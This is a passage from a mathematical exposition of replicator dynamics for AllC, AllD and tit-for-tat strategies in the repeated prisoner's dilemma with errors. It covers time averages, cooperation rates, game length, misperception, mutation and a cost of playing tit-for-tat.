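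The average TFT share can also be derived by comparing only the payoffs of AllC and AllD. With the original payoffs, log(x/y) changes at the rate P₁ − P₂ = θ(bθz − c). It must return to its starting value after each cycle, so bθz must equal c on average. The ratio of AllC to AllD rises while z is above c/(bθ) and falls by the same factor while z is below it. Baek and colleagues describe TFT players as equalizing the shares of the other two strategies, although AllD always displaces AllC when TFT is absent.

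A population that starts below the line ends in universal defection, so its averages are x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. One that starts exactly on the line converges to the AllD–TFT edge point, and so do its averages. *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2007) proves that if all strategies are present at the start and the average shares converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. The three outcomes here match that result, because the game has exactly three Nash equilibria when c is below bθ, and each is the long-run average for one group of starting points.

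Since almost no population starts exactly on the line, a plot of the averages against c has two branches. On the cycling branch, the TFT share rises linearly from 0 to 1 as c goes from 0 to bθ, while the AllC and AllD shares both fall from 1/2 to 0. On the other branch, the AllD share is 1 at every c. The branches do not approach each other as c increases. Just below c = bθ, a cycling population has almost no defectors on average, but just above it the cycling branch disappears and AllD takes over.

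### The numerical averages

Baek and colleagues found the same two branches in the numerical work described earlier. For each starting mix, they discarded an initial period and averaged the shares over the rest. On the cycling branch, the averages agreed "very well" with the shares at F.

The theorem guarantees the agreement with F, so the agreement is mainly a check on the payoffs and the numerical integration. Averages are a weak test of the integration, because a small numerical error can shift the population to another closed orbit, which has the same averages.

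Discarding the initial part of a trajectory does not change the limit of the average on either branch. A closed orbit has no initial phase, because the population repeats the same cycle from the start. Below the line, discarding the early part only makes the average approach universal defection sooner.

How long the averaging must last depends on the orbit. Integrating the equation for log(x/y) gives the exact error in the average TFT share after time T:

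average z − c/(bθ) = [change in log(x/y)] / (bθ²T)

The change in log(x/y) cannot exceed the difference between its highest and lowest values on the orbit. This sets an upper limit on the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the approximate times are:

| Lowest TFT share on the orbit | Length of one cycle | Averaging time that guarantees an error below 0.01 |
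|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 430 | 8,900 |
| 0.021 | 3,000 | 71,000 |

The guarantee holds no matter where on the orbit the averaging starts. An average over a whole number of cycles would be exact, but computing one requires knowing the cycle's length.

### Average payoff and cooperation

A cycling population earns the same payoff on average as one that stays at F, though this is a deduction from the equations and not a published finding. The population's average payoff P̄ contains products of shares, so its average over time need not equal its value at the average mix. But the proof of the theorem shows that P̄ has the same average over time as AllC's payoff P₁, and that average equals the value of P₁ at F.

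TFT's payoff at F is the easiest to calculate. TFT earns (b − c)/2 against itself. In the table of nine payoffs, its payoffs against AllC and AllD add up to b − c, and it meets the two equally often at F, so it also averages (b − c)/2 against them. The payoff at F, and hence the average over every cycle, is therefore (b − c)/2. At c = 0.5 this is 0.25, which matches the payoff of all three strategies at F in the earlier table.

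Every cooperative move lowers one player's payoff by c and raises another's by b, so the population's mean payoff is (b − c) times the proportion of cooperative moves. A long-run average payoff of (b − c)/2 therefore means that half of all moves are cooperative in the long run. This proportion is the same for every c below bθ, every error rate that allows cycles, and every closed orbit.

At c = 0.1, the average mix is 45 per cent AllC, 45 per cent AllD and 10 per cent TFT. At c = 0.9, it is 4, 4 and 92 per cent. Both populations cooperate half the time on average, but for different reasons. In the first, nearly equal numbers of players always intend to cooperate and always intend to defect. In the second, most players use TFT and keep copying one another's mistakes.

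A formula for the cooperation rate at any moment makes the reason clearer. Weighting the cooperation rates derived earlier for each pairing by the population shares gives

cooperation rate = 1/2 + θ(1 + θz)(x − y)/2

Cooperation is therefore above one half when AllC is more common than AllD, and below one half when it is rarer. The duality that exchanges AllC and AllD maps each closed orbit to itself, traversed in reverse, and changes a cooperation rate of r to 1 − r. Each moment at which 10 per cent of moves are cooperative is thus matched by another at which 90 per cent are, so cooperation averages one half over the orbit.

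On the AllD branch, players cooperate only by mistake, so the cooperation rate is ε, or 1 per cent in the example, and the payoff is (b − c)ε, or 0.005. A cycling population earns 50 times as much, which is about half of the 0.495 that an AllC population would earn.

Lowering c therefore raises long-run cooperation only by making a population less likely to end in defection. With ε = 0.01 and all starting mixes equally likely, the expected long-run cooperation rate is 48 per cent at c = 0.5 and 34 per cent at c = 0.9. Making errors rarer also raises cooperation only in this way. In the endless game without errors, almost every population ends in full cooperation, but with any positive error rate, a population that escapes universal defection cooperates only half the time on average.

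### What the averages hide

An average cooperation rate of one half can conceal large swings. In the 88-unit cycle, cooperation and payoff per head change as follows:

| Time | Cooperation rate | Payoff per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.072 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 63 | 0.86 | 0.428 |
| 78 | 0.91 | 0.455 |
| 88 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The cooperation rate is the same at times 0 and 44, but the mix of strategies is different. At time 0, 40 per cent of players use AllC and 40 per cent use AllD, while at time 44, 94 per cent use TFT.

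The 3,000-unit cycle is more extreme. Nearly everyone plays AllD for about a quarter of the time, TFT for roughly half and AllC for the remaining quarter. About 1 per cent of moves are cooperative in the AllD phase, half in the TFT phase and almost all in the AllC phase. The average mix is still 24.5 per cent AllC, 24.5 per cent AllD and 51.0 per cent TFT, but the population spends almost no time near it. Someone who watched for only 500 units could easily mistake the AllD phase for a permanent outcome.

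The averages also contain no information about how long a cycle takes. For small orbits around F, the eigenvalues give a period of

4πb / (c√θ(bθ − c))

At c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the period is 53 time units, as found earlier. It falls only to about 50 as errors become very rare, but rises to 94 at ε = 0.1, because F is then closer to its merger with the TFT corner. One unit is the time in which a strategy that earns 1 more than the population average (the full benefit b in this example) multiplies its share by e, about 2.7. The number of generations or rounds of imitation in one unit depends on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction or imitation, which the model does not specify.

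Larger orbits take longer, and the period grows without bound as the orbits approach the dividing line and the edges. Two populations with identical averages can therefore differ greatly in how long their cycles last and how close each strategy comes to extinction.

### When the theorem fails

The proof requires every share to stay above some positive level. Below the dividing line, the AllC and TFT shares both fall towards zero, so this condition fails. In the example, log x eventually falls by about 0.49 per unit of time, so its total change divided by T tends to about −0.49 instead of zero. AllC therefore earns about 0.49 less than the population average in the long run, so the strategies' average payoffs are not equal. The average shares still converge, but to universal defection rather than F.

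Hofbauer and colleagues show that one part of the result holds even then. A player who always used a strategy present at the start would not have earned more in the long run than the population average, because the logarithm of a strategy's share can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. On a closed orbit all three strategies earn the population average in the long run, while below the line only AllD does.

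In other games, the average shares may not converge. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win has a payoff of 0.55 and a loss has a payoff of −1. The population spirals outward and passes close to the three corners in turn. It approaches each corner at a rate of 1 and leaves at a rate of 0.55, so each stay lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

The latest stay then makes up about 45 per cent of the elapsed time, however long the population has been cycling. Each strategy's average share keeps moving between about 16 and 54 per cent and never settles at its fixed-point value of one third. The averages trace a triangle inside the triangle of population mixes. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer named such figures Shapley polygons after Lloyd Shapley, who first showed that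 learning in games can cycle.

The average payoff does converge in this example, but not to the payoff at the fixed point. A population at the fixed point earns −0.15 per head, because wins and losses are equally frequent but losses are larger. Near a corner, almost everyone meets players of the same strategy and earns zero, so the long-run average payoff is zero. The cycling population therefore earns more than one that stays at the fixed point, whereas with AllC, AllD and TFT, a population on a closed orbit earns the same on average as one at the fixed point.

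The ring of saddle points and connecting paths round the edges of this game is called a heteroclinic cycle. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, found that when such a cycle attracts nearby populations, the time averages fail to converge from almost all starting points. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) describes a four-corner cycle in a game between investors and trustees. There too, each visit to a corner is longer than the previous one by a constant factor, and the average payoff converges although the average shares do not.

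The region above the dividing line also has a ring of saddle points around its edge. But a population on a closed orbit gets no closer to that edge from one cycle to the next, so its averages converge.

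## Which errors occur and how long the game lasts

A cycling population cooperates half the time if the game is endless and intended cooperation and intended defection fail equally often. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, the figure rises to 92 per cent. If the game is endless but intended defections never fail, cooperation disappears.

### The fixed point and the dividing line for any w and k

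In the reduced matrix, a TFT player earns δ = wε more than AllC against an AllC partner, and κ = 1 − w + wkε less than AllD against an AllD partner. Because the average payoff is P̄ = (1 + σ)zP₃, TFT can earn exactly the average in only two ways. Either z = ẑ, which is the dividing line, or P₃ = 0. The interior fixed point F is not on the line, so all three reduced payoffs are zero there. This gives x = κσz and y = δσz, and since the shares sum to 1,

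z = c/(bθ)

x = [κ/(1 − θ)] · (1 − c/(bθ))

y = [δ/(1 − θ)] · (1 − c/(bθ))

The TFT share has the same form as in the symmetric case, and AllC and AllD divide the rest in the ratio κ to δ. The dividing line is at

ẑ = c(1 − θ)/(θ(b − c))

A TFT player can fail to return the partner's last move because the match ends or because of an error, and 1 − θ = (1 − w) + w(k + 1)ε combines these two causes. Shorter games and more frequent errors therefore raise the line, and they also raise the TFT share at F, which exists only if bθ exceeds c.

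Brandt and Sigmund note that AllD's basin can be made as small as one likes if errors are rare enough and w is close enough to 1. Sigmund's later book mentions only the condition on w, but the formula requires both, because ẑ stays positive at w = 1 as long as errors occur.

### Why cycling populations cooperate as often as two TFT players

The same errors arise if, in every round, a player defects with probability ε regardless of intention, cooperates with probability kε regardless of intention, and otherwise acts as intended. An intended cooperation then fails with probability ε and an intended defection with probability kε.

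In an endless game between two TFT players, each move can be traced back through the moves it copies to one that was made regardless of the player's intention. That original move is a cooperation with probability k/(1 + k), where k is the rate at which intended defections fail divided by the rate at which intended cooperations fail. The pair therefore cooperates in a fraction k/(1 + k) of moves in the long run, which is two thirds when k = 2 and about 9 per cent when k = 0.1.

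In a finite match, the chain may instead reach the first round, in which both players mean to cooperate. Let s be the pair's cooperation rate over a whole match. The first round has weight 1 − w, and in later rounds each player copies the other with the usual errors, so

s = (1 − w)(1 − ε) + wkε + θs

Solving for s gives

s = [κ − (1 − w)ε]/(1 − θ)

A cycling population has the same cooperation rate. By the time-average argument, its long-run payoff equals the payoff at F. All three reduced payoffs are zero at F, and the reduction consisted of subtracting what each strategy earns against itself. In the original payoffs, everyone at F therefore earns

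(b − c)[x(1 − ε) + ykε + zs]

The brackets contain the cooperation rates of the three strategies among their own kind. Since x and y are in the ratio κ to δ, the average rate for AllC and AllD is

[κ(1 − ε) + δkε]/(1 − θ) = [κ − (1 − w)ε]/(1 − θ) = s

The whole expression therefore equals (b − c)s, so the cooperation rate is s. The cost-to-benefit ratio does not affect this rate, but it does affect which strategies produce it.

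### Shorter games

For b = 1, c = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and k = 1, the formulas give:

| w | Average rounds | Average AllC | Average AllD | Average TFT | Average cooperation | ẑ | Share of triangle ending in AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | endless | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.510 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.324 | 0.161 | 0.515 | 0.66 | 0.031 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.399 | 0.064 | 0.537 | 0.86 | 0.074 | 14% |
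| 0.9 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.567 | 0.92 | 0.134 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.147 | 0.002 | 0.850 | 0.98 | 0.701 | 91% |

(The averages apply to populations that start above the dividing line.)

Shorter games make the cycles more cooperative but harder to reach. Both effects arise because TFT players cooperate in the first round. In a short game, errors have little time to disrupt their cooperation. But TFT players also lose c in the first round against every defector, and a short game gives them fewer later rounds with one another to make up the loss.

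If all starting mixes are equally likely, the two effects combine to give an expected long-run cooperation rate of 48 per cent in the endless game, 62 per cent at w = 0.99, 69 per cent at w = 0.9 and 10 per cent at w = 0.6. The maximum is about 73 per cent, at an average of twenty rounds. This optimum depends on the assumption about starting points. Populations with very few TFT players have the best chance of escaping defection when the game is endless.

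Sun and colleagues found a different pattern for imitation on networks. For deterministic strategies that react to the partner's last move, repetition helped cooperation least at a continuation probability of about 0.9. For every other class of strategies they examined, longer games were steadily less favourable to cooperation. They assume that payoffs only slightly affect who imitates whom, so their measure does not depend on basins of attraction, and the two results do not contradict each other.

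In short games, the average share of AllD is low, but its swings are larger than in the endless game. In the endless game, on an orbit where the TFT share falls to a minimum of 30 per cent, AllD never drops below 4 per cent. At w = 0.9, on the orbit with the same TFT minimum, AllD averages 3.3 per cent but falls below one in a billion and later climbs to 43 per cent. A real population would lose its defectors at the low point, and the cycle would stop until new ones arrived.

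Error rates in experiments are much higher than 1 per cent. Boyd and Mathew (2021) report that laboratory studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors use rates of 12.5 to 15 per cent. If both kinds of move fail 12.5 per cent of the time and w = 0.9, ẑ is 0.48 and 73 per cent of starting points in the triangle lead to defection. In populations that cycle, players cooperate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when ε is 0.01.

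### When only intended cooperation fails

Many models set k = 0, so that an intended cooperation can fail but an intended defection cannot. Sigmund justifies this by arguing that someone who wants to give may be out of funds, whereas hardly anyone gives money away out of absent-mindedness. The convention is common in work on indirect reciprocity, where *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) and *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) both let intended cooperation fail. Whether intended defections can fail too makes a large difference in an endless game between the same two players, although Brandt and Sigmund found that it makes little difference in their model of indirect reciprocity.

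Two TFT players with ε = 0.01 cooperate for about 50 rounds before one of them defects by mistake. They then take turns defecting, so one player intends to cooperate in each round, and after about another 100 rounds one of these attempts fails. Both players then defect forever because an intended defection never fails, and their average payoff over an endless game is zero.

TFT players therefore end up defecting against both TFT and AllD players, just as AllD players do. Every point on the AllD–TFT edge is a fixed point with no cooperation in the long run. Inside the triangle, the reduced payoffs are P₂ = x for AllD and P₃ = εx for TFT, so AllD gains on TFT as long as any AllC players remain. There is no interior fixed point, and every population that starts inside the triangle ends on the AllD–TFT edge.

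AllC players can still spread for a while. A few AllC players entering a population of AllD and TFT earn more than the residents if the TFT share is above c/(b(1 − ε)), which is 0.505 in the example. If they enter when 80 per cent play TFT and 20 per cent play AllD, AllC rises to about 25 per cent of the population, but AllD exploits it and gains on TFT. By the time AllC has disappeared, 29 per cent play TFT and 71 per cent play AllD, so further entries by AllC fail immediately.

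This resembles the error-free game, in which a few defectors may spread through a population of cooperators and then die out. Brandt and Sigmund call the two phase portraits mirror images, and the reduced matrix shows that the match is exact. An error-free game with continuation probability w has δ = 0 and κ = 1 − w, while the endless game with k = 0 has δ = ε and κ = 0. If w = 1 − ε, the two games have the same θ and σ, but their values of δ and κ are swapped. This swap has the same effect as exchanging AllC with AllD and reversing time. An endless game in which 1 per cent of intended cooperations fail is therefore the mirror image of an error-free game that lasts 100 rounds on average, and both have the thresholds 0.0101 and 0.505.

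If w is below 1, κ is positive even when k is zero, so the closed orbits return. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the long-run averages on them are:

| w | Average rounds | Cooperation if k = 1 | Cooperation if k = 0 | AllD share if k = 0 | ẑ if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.036 | 0.122 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.244 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.449 | 0.011 |

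Assuming that intended defections never fail (k = 0) has little effect in short games of about ten rounds, because most matches end before two TFT players become stuck in mutual defection. The assumption has a large effect in very long games, such as those of a thousand rounds, because two TFT players then spend most of the match defecting.

### The order of the limits

Theorists often simplify the repeated game by assuming that it is very long and that errors are very rare. Brandt and Sigmund point out that the result in this model depends on which assumption theorists take to its limit first.

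Suppose first that the game is endless and k is positive, and then let ε go to zero. The dividing line sinks to the bottom edge of the triangle, and AllD's basin vanishes. The payoffs become those of a rock-paper-scissors game. For b = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 1, they are:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| **AllD** | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| **TFT** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

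AllD displaces AllC, TFT displaces AllD, and AllC displaces TFT. At the fixed point F, which contains all three strategies, TFT has a share of c/b, and AllC and AllD make up the rest in the ratio k to 1. Every other population with all three strategies cycles forever, and its average cooperation rate is k/(1 + k), which is one half here because k = 1.

As ε goes to zero with w held below 1, δ vanishes but κ does not, so the AllD share at F goes to zero and F moves to the AllC–TFT edge. The cycles also slow down. At w = 0.9, the smallest cycles take about 120 units of time when ε is 0.01 and about 1,000 when it is 0.0001. In the limit the population comes to rest, as in the error-free game. If w then goes to 1, the game becomes the error-free endless game, in which almost every population ends in full cooperation.

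The two orders thus give average cooperation rates of k/(1 + k) and 1. When k = 0, the first gives no cooperation and the second gives full cooperation.

What decides between these outcomes is the number of errors in a match. Let m = wε/(1 − w), the average number of times that a player who always intends to cooperate fails to do so after the first round. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for s by 1 − w gives

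s = (1 − ε + km)/(1 + (k + 1)m)

If errors are rare, s depends almost entirely on m and k. The average cooperation rates for k = 1 are:

| Average rounds | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Cooperation falls towards one half down each column, as the game gets longer, and rises towards 1 from left to right along each row, as errors get rarer. If the game becomes ten times longer while errors become ten times rarer, cooperation hardly changes. Cooperation therefore has many possible limits besides the two extremes, a different one for each value of m.

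Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), who compared direct and indirect reciprocity in simulated populations, explain that many studies use the endless game because players' opening moves can then be ignored. They obtained similar results with a large but finite number of rounds. With AllC, AllD and TFT, the number of rounds must be large compared with 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, matches must average about 2,400 rounds for the cooperation rate to come within one percentage point of its value in the endless game. For people or animals who meet a few dozen times and seldom make mistakes, the error-free game is a better guide than the endless game with errors to how much a cycling population cooperates. But it is a poor guide to whether the population keeps cycling, because any positive error rate removes the line of fixed points where the population could come to rest.

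### Misread moves

Players can also carry out their intentions correctly but misread what happened. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, distinguishes mistakes about the opponent's move from mistakes about one's own. Mistakes about one's own move have no effect here, because none of AllC, AllD and TFT depends on the player's own previous moves. Boyd and Mathew's model includes players who defect by accident and believe they cooperated. For these three strategies, that is the same as an execution error with k = 0.

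Mistakes about the opponent's move affect only TFT. Suppose that the game is endless and that a TFT player misreads the partner's last move with probability ε, whichever move it was. AllC now always cooperates and AllD never does. TFT cooperates at rate 1 − ε with AllC, at rate ε with AllD and at rate 1/2 with another TFT player. The payoffs are:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
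| **AllC** | b − c | −c | b(1 − ε) − c |
| **AllD** | b | 0 | bε |
| **TFT** | b − c(1 − ε) | −cε | (b − c)/2 |

If we subtract each column's diagonal entry and divide by c, we get:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 0 | −1 | β |
| **AllD** | 1 | 0 | −β |
| **TFT** | ε | −ε | 0 |

Here β = (b(1 − 2ε) − c)/(2c), as before. This is the reduced matrix for symmetric execution errors, so F, ẑ, the closed orbits and the average shares are the same. The only change in the dynamics is that the population moves faster, by about 2 per cent when ε is 0.01, because the divisor is c instead of c(1 − 2ε).

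The two kinds of error give matching results because a TFT player's next intention depends only on the move that the player registers. If the partner means to cooperate, the TFT player registers a defection with probability ε, whether the partner slipped or the TFT player misread the move. Intentions under execution errors therefore follow the same pattern as actual moves under misperception. An execution error can then change the move when the player acts on that intention. So every payoff in Baek and colleagues' table for execution errors equals 1 − 2ε times the corresponding payoff under misperception, plus (b − c)ε. For AllC against TFT in the example, this is 0.98 × 0.49 + 0.005 = 0.4852.

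The same argument works for any w and k if TFT misreads a cooperation with probability ε and a defection with probability kε. Only the cooperation rates change, and the change is slight. A population of defectors now never cooperates, and a cycling population cooperates at the rate κ/(1 − θ), which is 92.4 per cent at w = 0.9 instead of 91.5.

If players can both slip and misread, a TFT player registers the opposite of what the partner intended when exactly one of the two errors occurs. In the endless game with symmetric errors of 1 per cent each, this happens 1.98 per cent of the time. The dividing line is then at 0.041, about twice as high as with one kind of error alone.

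This equivalence does not hold for every strategy. It fails for contrite tit-for-tat, in which players accept retaliation for their own slips but cannot settle a disagreement about who slipped. Boyd and Mathew propose a version in which a player calls in a third party whenever they believe that their partner has defected without justification. Both players accept the verdict, even if it is wrong, so they agree again about who owes whom a cooperative move. If the arbitrator is moderately accurate, the strategy can resist a range of invaders, including AllC and AllD, even when errors are frequent. When errors are rare, the required accuracy is about b/(b + c), or 75 per cent if b is three times c.

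## Mutation and a cost of playing tit-for-tat

The closed orbits persist when the error rates or the length of the game change, as long as δ and κ are both positive, but a population pushed off one orbit does not return to it. A little mutation moves the population inwards on each cycle, which turns the orbits into spirals towards F. A small cost of playing TFT moves it outwards until everyone defects. Together, mutation and the cost can produce a single cycle that nearby orbits approach, which is impossible under the replicator equation alone with three strategies.

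### Mutation turns the loops into spirals

Baek and colleagues add mutation to the symmetric case. Players have offspring in proportion to their payoff, and a small fraction μ of the offspring switch to one of the other two strategies, half to each. AllC then loses μxP₁ through its own mutants and gains half of the mutants of AllD and TFT, so its equation becomes

dx/dt = x(P₁ − P̄) + (μ/2)(P̄ − 3xP₁)

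The equations for AllD and TFT have the same form. P₁ and P̄ must be the original payoffs, not the reduced ones, because the column rule does not hold when mutation depends on payoff.

At F, every strategy earns (b − c)/2, so mutation changes the AllC share x at the rate μ(b − c)(1 − 3x)/4. This rate is positive when x is below one third and negative when it is above, so mutation pulls the population towards equal shares of the three strategies.

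When mutation is rare, only three of the six fixed points for c < bθ remain in the triangle, each slightly displaced: F, the AllD corner and the AllD–TFT edge point. At each of the other three, at least one absent strategy would earn more than average, so its mutants multiply and the population moves away. The three that remain are the game's Nash equilibria. There, selection removes any mutants of absent strategies, and a small inflow of mutants can balance that loss.

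F was neutrally stable without mutation. With mutation, its eigenvalues acquire the real part

−μ(b − c)[(b − c)² + 2c²] / (4c(bθ − c))

which holds when μ is much smaller than ε and ε is itself small. The real part is negative, so nearby populations spiral in. But they do so very slowly. For b = 1, ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001:

| c | Rate of convergence | Time to halve the distance to F | Number of small cycles in that time |
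|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00021 | 3,300 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.00004 | 18,000 | 340 |
| 0.9 | 0.00006 | 12,000 | 70 |

At c = 0.5, each cycle brings the population only about 0.2 per cent closer to F, so the orbit would probably look closed over a dozen cycles.

Larger cycles shrink faster because they bring strategies closer to extinction, where a fixed inflow of mutants has a larger effect. A rough calculation for the 88-unit cycle described earlier gives a pull several times as strong as the one near F.

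Mutation also removes the unrealistically small shares on the largest closed orbits, where AllC could fall to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸. When nearly everyone defects, the mutant offspring of defectors now keep AllC at about five players in ten million, so a large population could still contain some.

### Mutation helps AllC when cooperation is cheap

Mutation breaks the duality between AllC and AllD, so their shares at F are no longer equal. According to Baek and colleagues' approximation, the AllC share rises by

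μb(b − c)(bθ − 3c) / (4c²θ(bθ − c))

and the AllD share falls by the same amount, while the TFT share stays at c/(bθ). AllC therefore outnumbers AllD if c is below bθ/3, which is 0.327 in the running example.

At the threshold c = bθ/3, TFT makes up one third of the population at F. If c is lower, TFT's share is below one third, and mutation adds more TFT players than it removes. The population can stay at rest only if selection removes the surplus, which happens when AllC outnumbers AllD. If c is higher, TFT's share is above one third, and mutation reduces it. Selection must then increase TFT's share, which requires more AllD than AllC.

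With μ = 0.0001, the shift is usually tiny. At c = 0.5, AllC loses about 0.006 percentage points. At c = 0.1, it gains about 0.18 points, which raises the cooperation rate from 50 to 50.2 per cent. The shift grows as μ/c², so it is large only when c is comparable to the square root of μ, which is 0.01 here. At c = 0.02, the equations give about 56 per cent AllC and 42 per cent AllD.

Baek and colleagues summarise this by saying that mutation favours cooperation when the cost-to-benefit ratio is below about one third. That is correct, but at such low mutation rates, mutation's effect on the mix at F matters much less than its effect on defecting populations.

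### When mutation rescues a population of defectors

Without mutation, populations near universal defection converge to it, whatever the cost of playing TFT. Mutation keeps a few TFT players in a population of defectors, and if there are enough of them they can spread.

Suppose that almost everyone plays AllD. For small error rates, the TFT share then changes at roughly the rate

dz/dt ≈ (b − c)z²/2 − cεz + μ(b − c)ε/2

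The first term is what TFT players gain by meeting one another. The second is what they lose by returning the defectors' accidental cooperation, and the third is the inflow of mutants. If μ is small enough, the right-hand side is zero at two values of z. The lower one is an attractor with almost universal defection, and the upper one is the threshold above which TFT spreads. For b = 1, ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, the TFT shares are:

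| c | At the attractor near AllD | At the threshold | At the threshold without mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

As c falls, the two points approach each other, and at a critical cost they meet and vanish. Such a collision between an attractor and a saddle point is called a saddle-node bifurcation. From the quadratic above, it happens when

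c/(b − c) = √(μ/ε)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.1, so c is about 0.09. Baek and colleagues' fuller formula gives practically the same value.

True bistability therefore begins near c = 0.09. Above this value, the population has two attractors, the spiral point F and a state close to universal defection. Their simulations reached the second attractor only above about c = 0.8, because every run started with at least 10 per cent TFT. Below 0.09, there is no attractor near AllD, and mutants alone are enough to start the spread of TFT. At c = 0.05, TFT takes about 5,000 units of time to become common in a population that starts with only defectors.

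Where this rescue works, a population that would have cooperated in 1 per cent of rounds ends up cooperating in about half of them. It works only if the cost of cooperation is low or mutation is frequent compared with errors, because the critical cost depends on the ratio of μ to ε. Rarer errors help because they reduce TFT's losses to defectors by more than they reduce the inflow of mutants.

You et al. conclude from the stability of F that, with mutation, these three strategies reach the same mixed state from any starting point. For their parameters, which are also ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, that is true only below c = 0.09. Eigenvalues with negative real parts at F show only that populations near F return to it, not that a population of defectors ever reaches it.

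### Mutation that depends on payoff

Few mutants enter a defecting population because defectors produce offspring in proportion to their payoff, which is only 0.005 per round at c = 0.5. The results therefore depend on the zero point of the payoff scale, which has no effect in the ordinary replicator equation.

If every player also earns 1 per round from activities outside the game, payoff differences stay the same, so selection is unchanged, but there are many more births and therefore more mutants. At c = 0.5, a population near F converges five times as fast. The change near AllD is much larger. In the quadratic for dz/dt, the inflow rises from μ(b − c)ε/2 to slightly more than μ/2, and the cost at which bistability begins rises from 0.09 to about 0.61. The condition for mutation to favour AllC at F, c < bθ/3, does not change.

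The figure of 0.09 applies to a population whose fitness comes only from the donation game. Biologists would usually assume some background fitness, and mutation then dislodges defectors considerably more effectively than Baek and colleagues' numbers suggest.

The equation also allows negative birth rates, which have no biological meaning. An AllC player in a population of defectors earns about −0.485, so the equation gives AllC a negative number of offspring and hence of mutants. The numerical effect is slight with μ = 0.0001, and a sufficiently large background payoff would make all birth rates positive.

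One can avoid both issues by letting adults switch strategy at a fixed rate, regardless of their payoff. Toupo and Strogatz (2015) take this approach in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, and explain that this additive form suits mutations in adults, while the payoff-weighted form suits mutations in offspring. In the social reading of the replicator equation, where mutation means experimenting with another strategy, the additive form seems more natural, unless successful people experiment more.

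### A cost of playing TFT pushes the cycles outwards

TFT players have to observe and remember their partner's last move, while AllC and AllD players can ignore it. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) combines the three strategies with mutation. According to Toupo and colleagues, its model also gives TFT a "complexity cost" that the other two strategies don't have. We call this cost v per round.

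The analyses below that include a cost of playing tit-for-tat leave out execution errors. But we can derive the effect of v from Brandt and Sigmund's payoffs at any symmetric error rate for which F exists, assuming an endless game without mutation.

The cost does not affect the comparison between AllC and AllD, so they still earn the same when the TFT share is c/(bθ). TFT must now make up for v. Compared with the average of AllC and AllD, it does better against AllD partners and worse against AllC partners, so F moves towards a mix with more AllD. Let d = x − y be the surplus of AllC over AllD, as before. TFT earns cθ²d/2 less than that average before the cost, and v less again because of it. The payoffs are equal when

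d = −2v/(cθ²)

To find out whether F attracts or repels, we need the equations for d and z:

dd/dt = cθ[βz(1 − z) − ((1 − z)² − d²)/2 − (β + ε)zd²] + vzd

dz/dt = cθzd[ε − (β + ε)z] − vz(1 − z)

The eigenvalues at F add up to the derivative of the first right-hand side with respect to d plus the derivative of the second with respect to z. This sum is

cθd[1 + ε − 4(β + ε)z] + v(3z − 1)

Since β + ε = θ(b − c)/(2c), inserting the values of d and z at F reduces it to v(b − c)/(bθ). When the population spirals, the two eigenvalues have the same real part, which is half of the sum:

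v(b − c)/(2bθ)

This is positive for every v above zero. However small the cost, F repels nearby populations. For b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01:

| v | AllC at F | AllD at F | TFT at F | Time in which a small deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.510 | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.510 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.349 | 0.510 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.453 | 0.510 | 27 |

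At v = 0.118, F reaches the AllD–TFT edge and leaves the triangle. Already at v = 0.05, a deviation from F roughly doubles with each cycle around it.

The cost also lets populations cross the line z = ẑ, but only downwards. Without the cost, TFT earns exactly the average payoff on this line, so its share stays constant. The cost reduces TFT's payoff there to below average, so its share falls. Below the line, AllD displaces AllC as before, and TFT, now at a further disadvantage, cannot recover.

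A population that spirals outwards from F will eventually cross the line unless a closed orbit farther out stops it, so the next question is whether such an orbit can exist.

### Why three strategies have no isolated cycle without mutation

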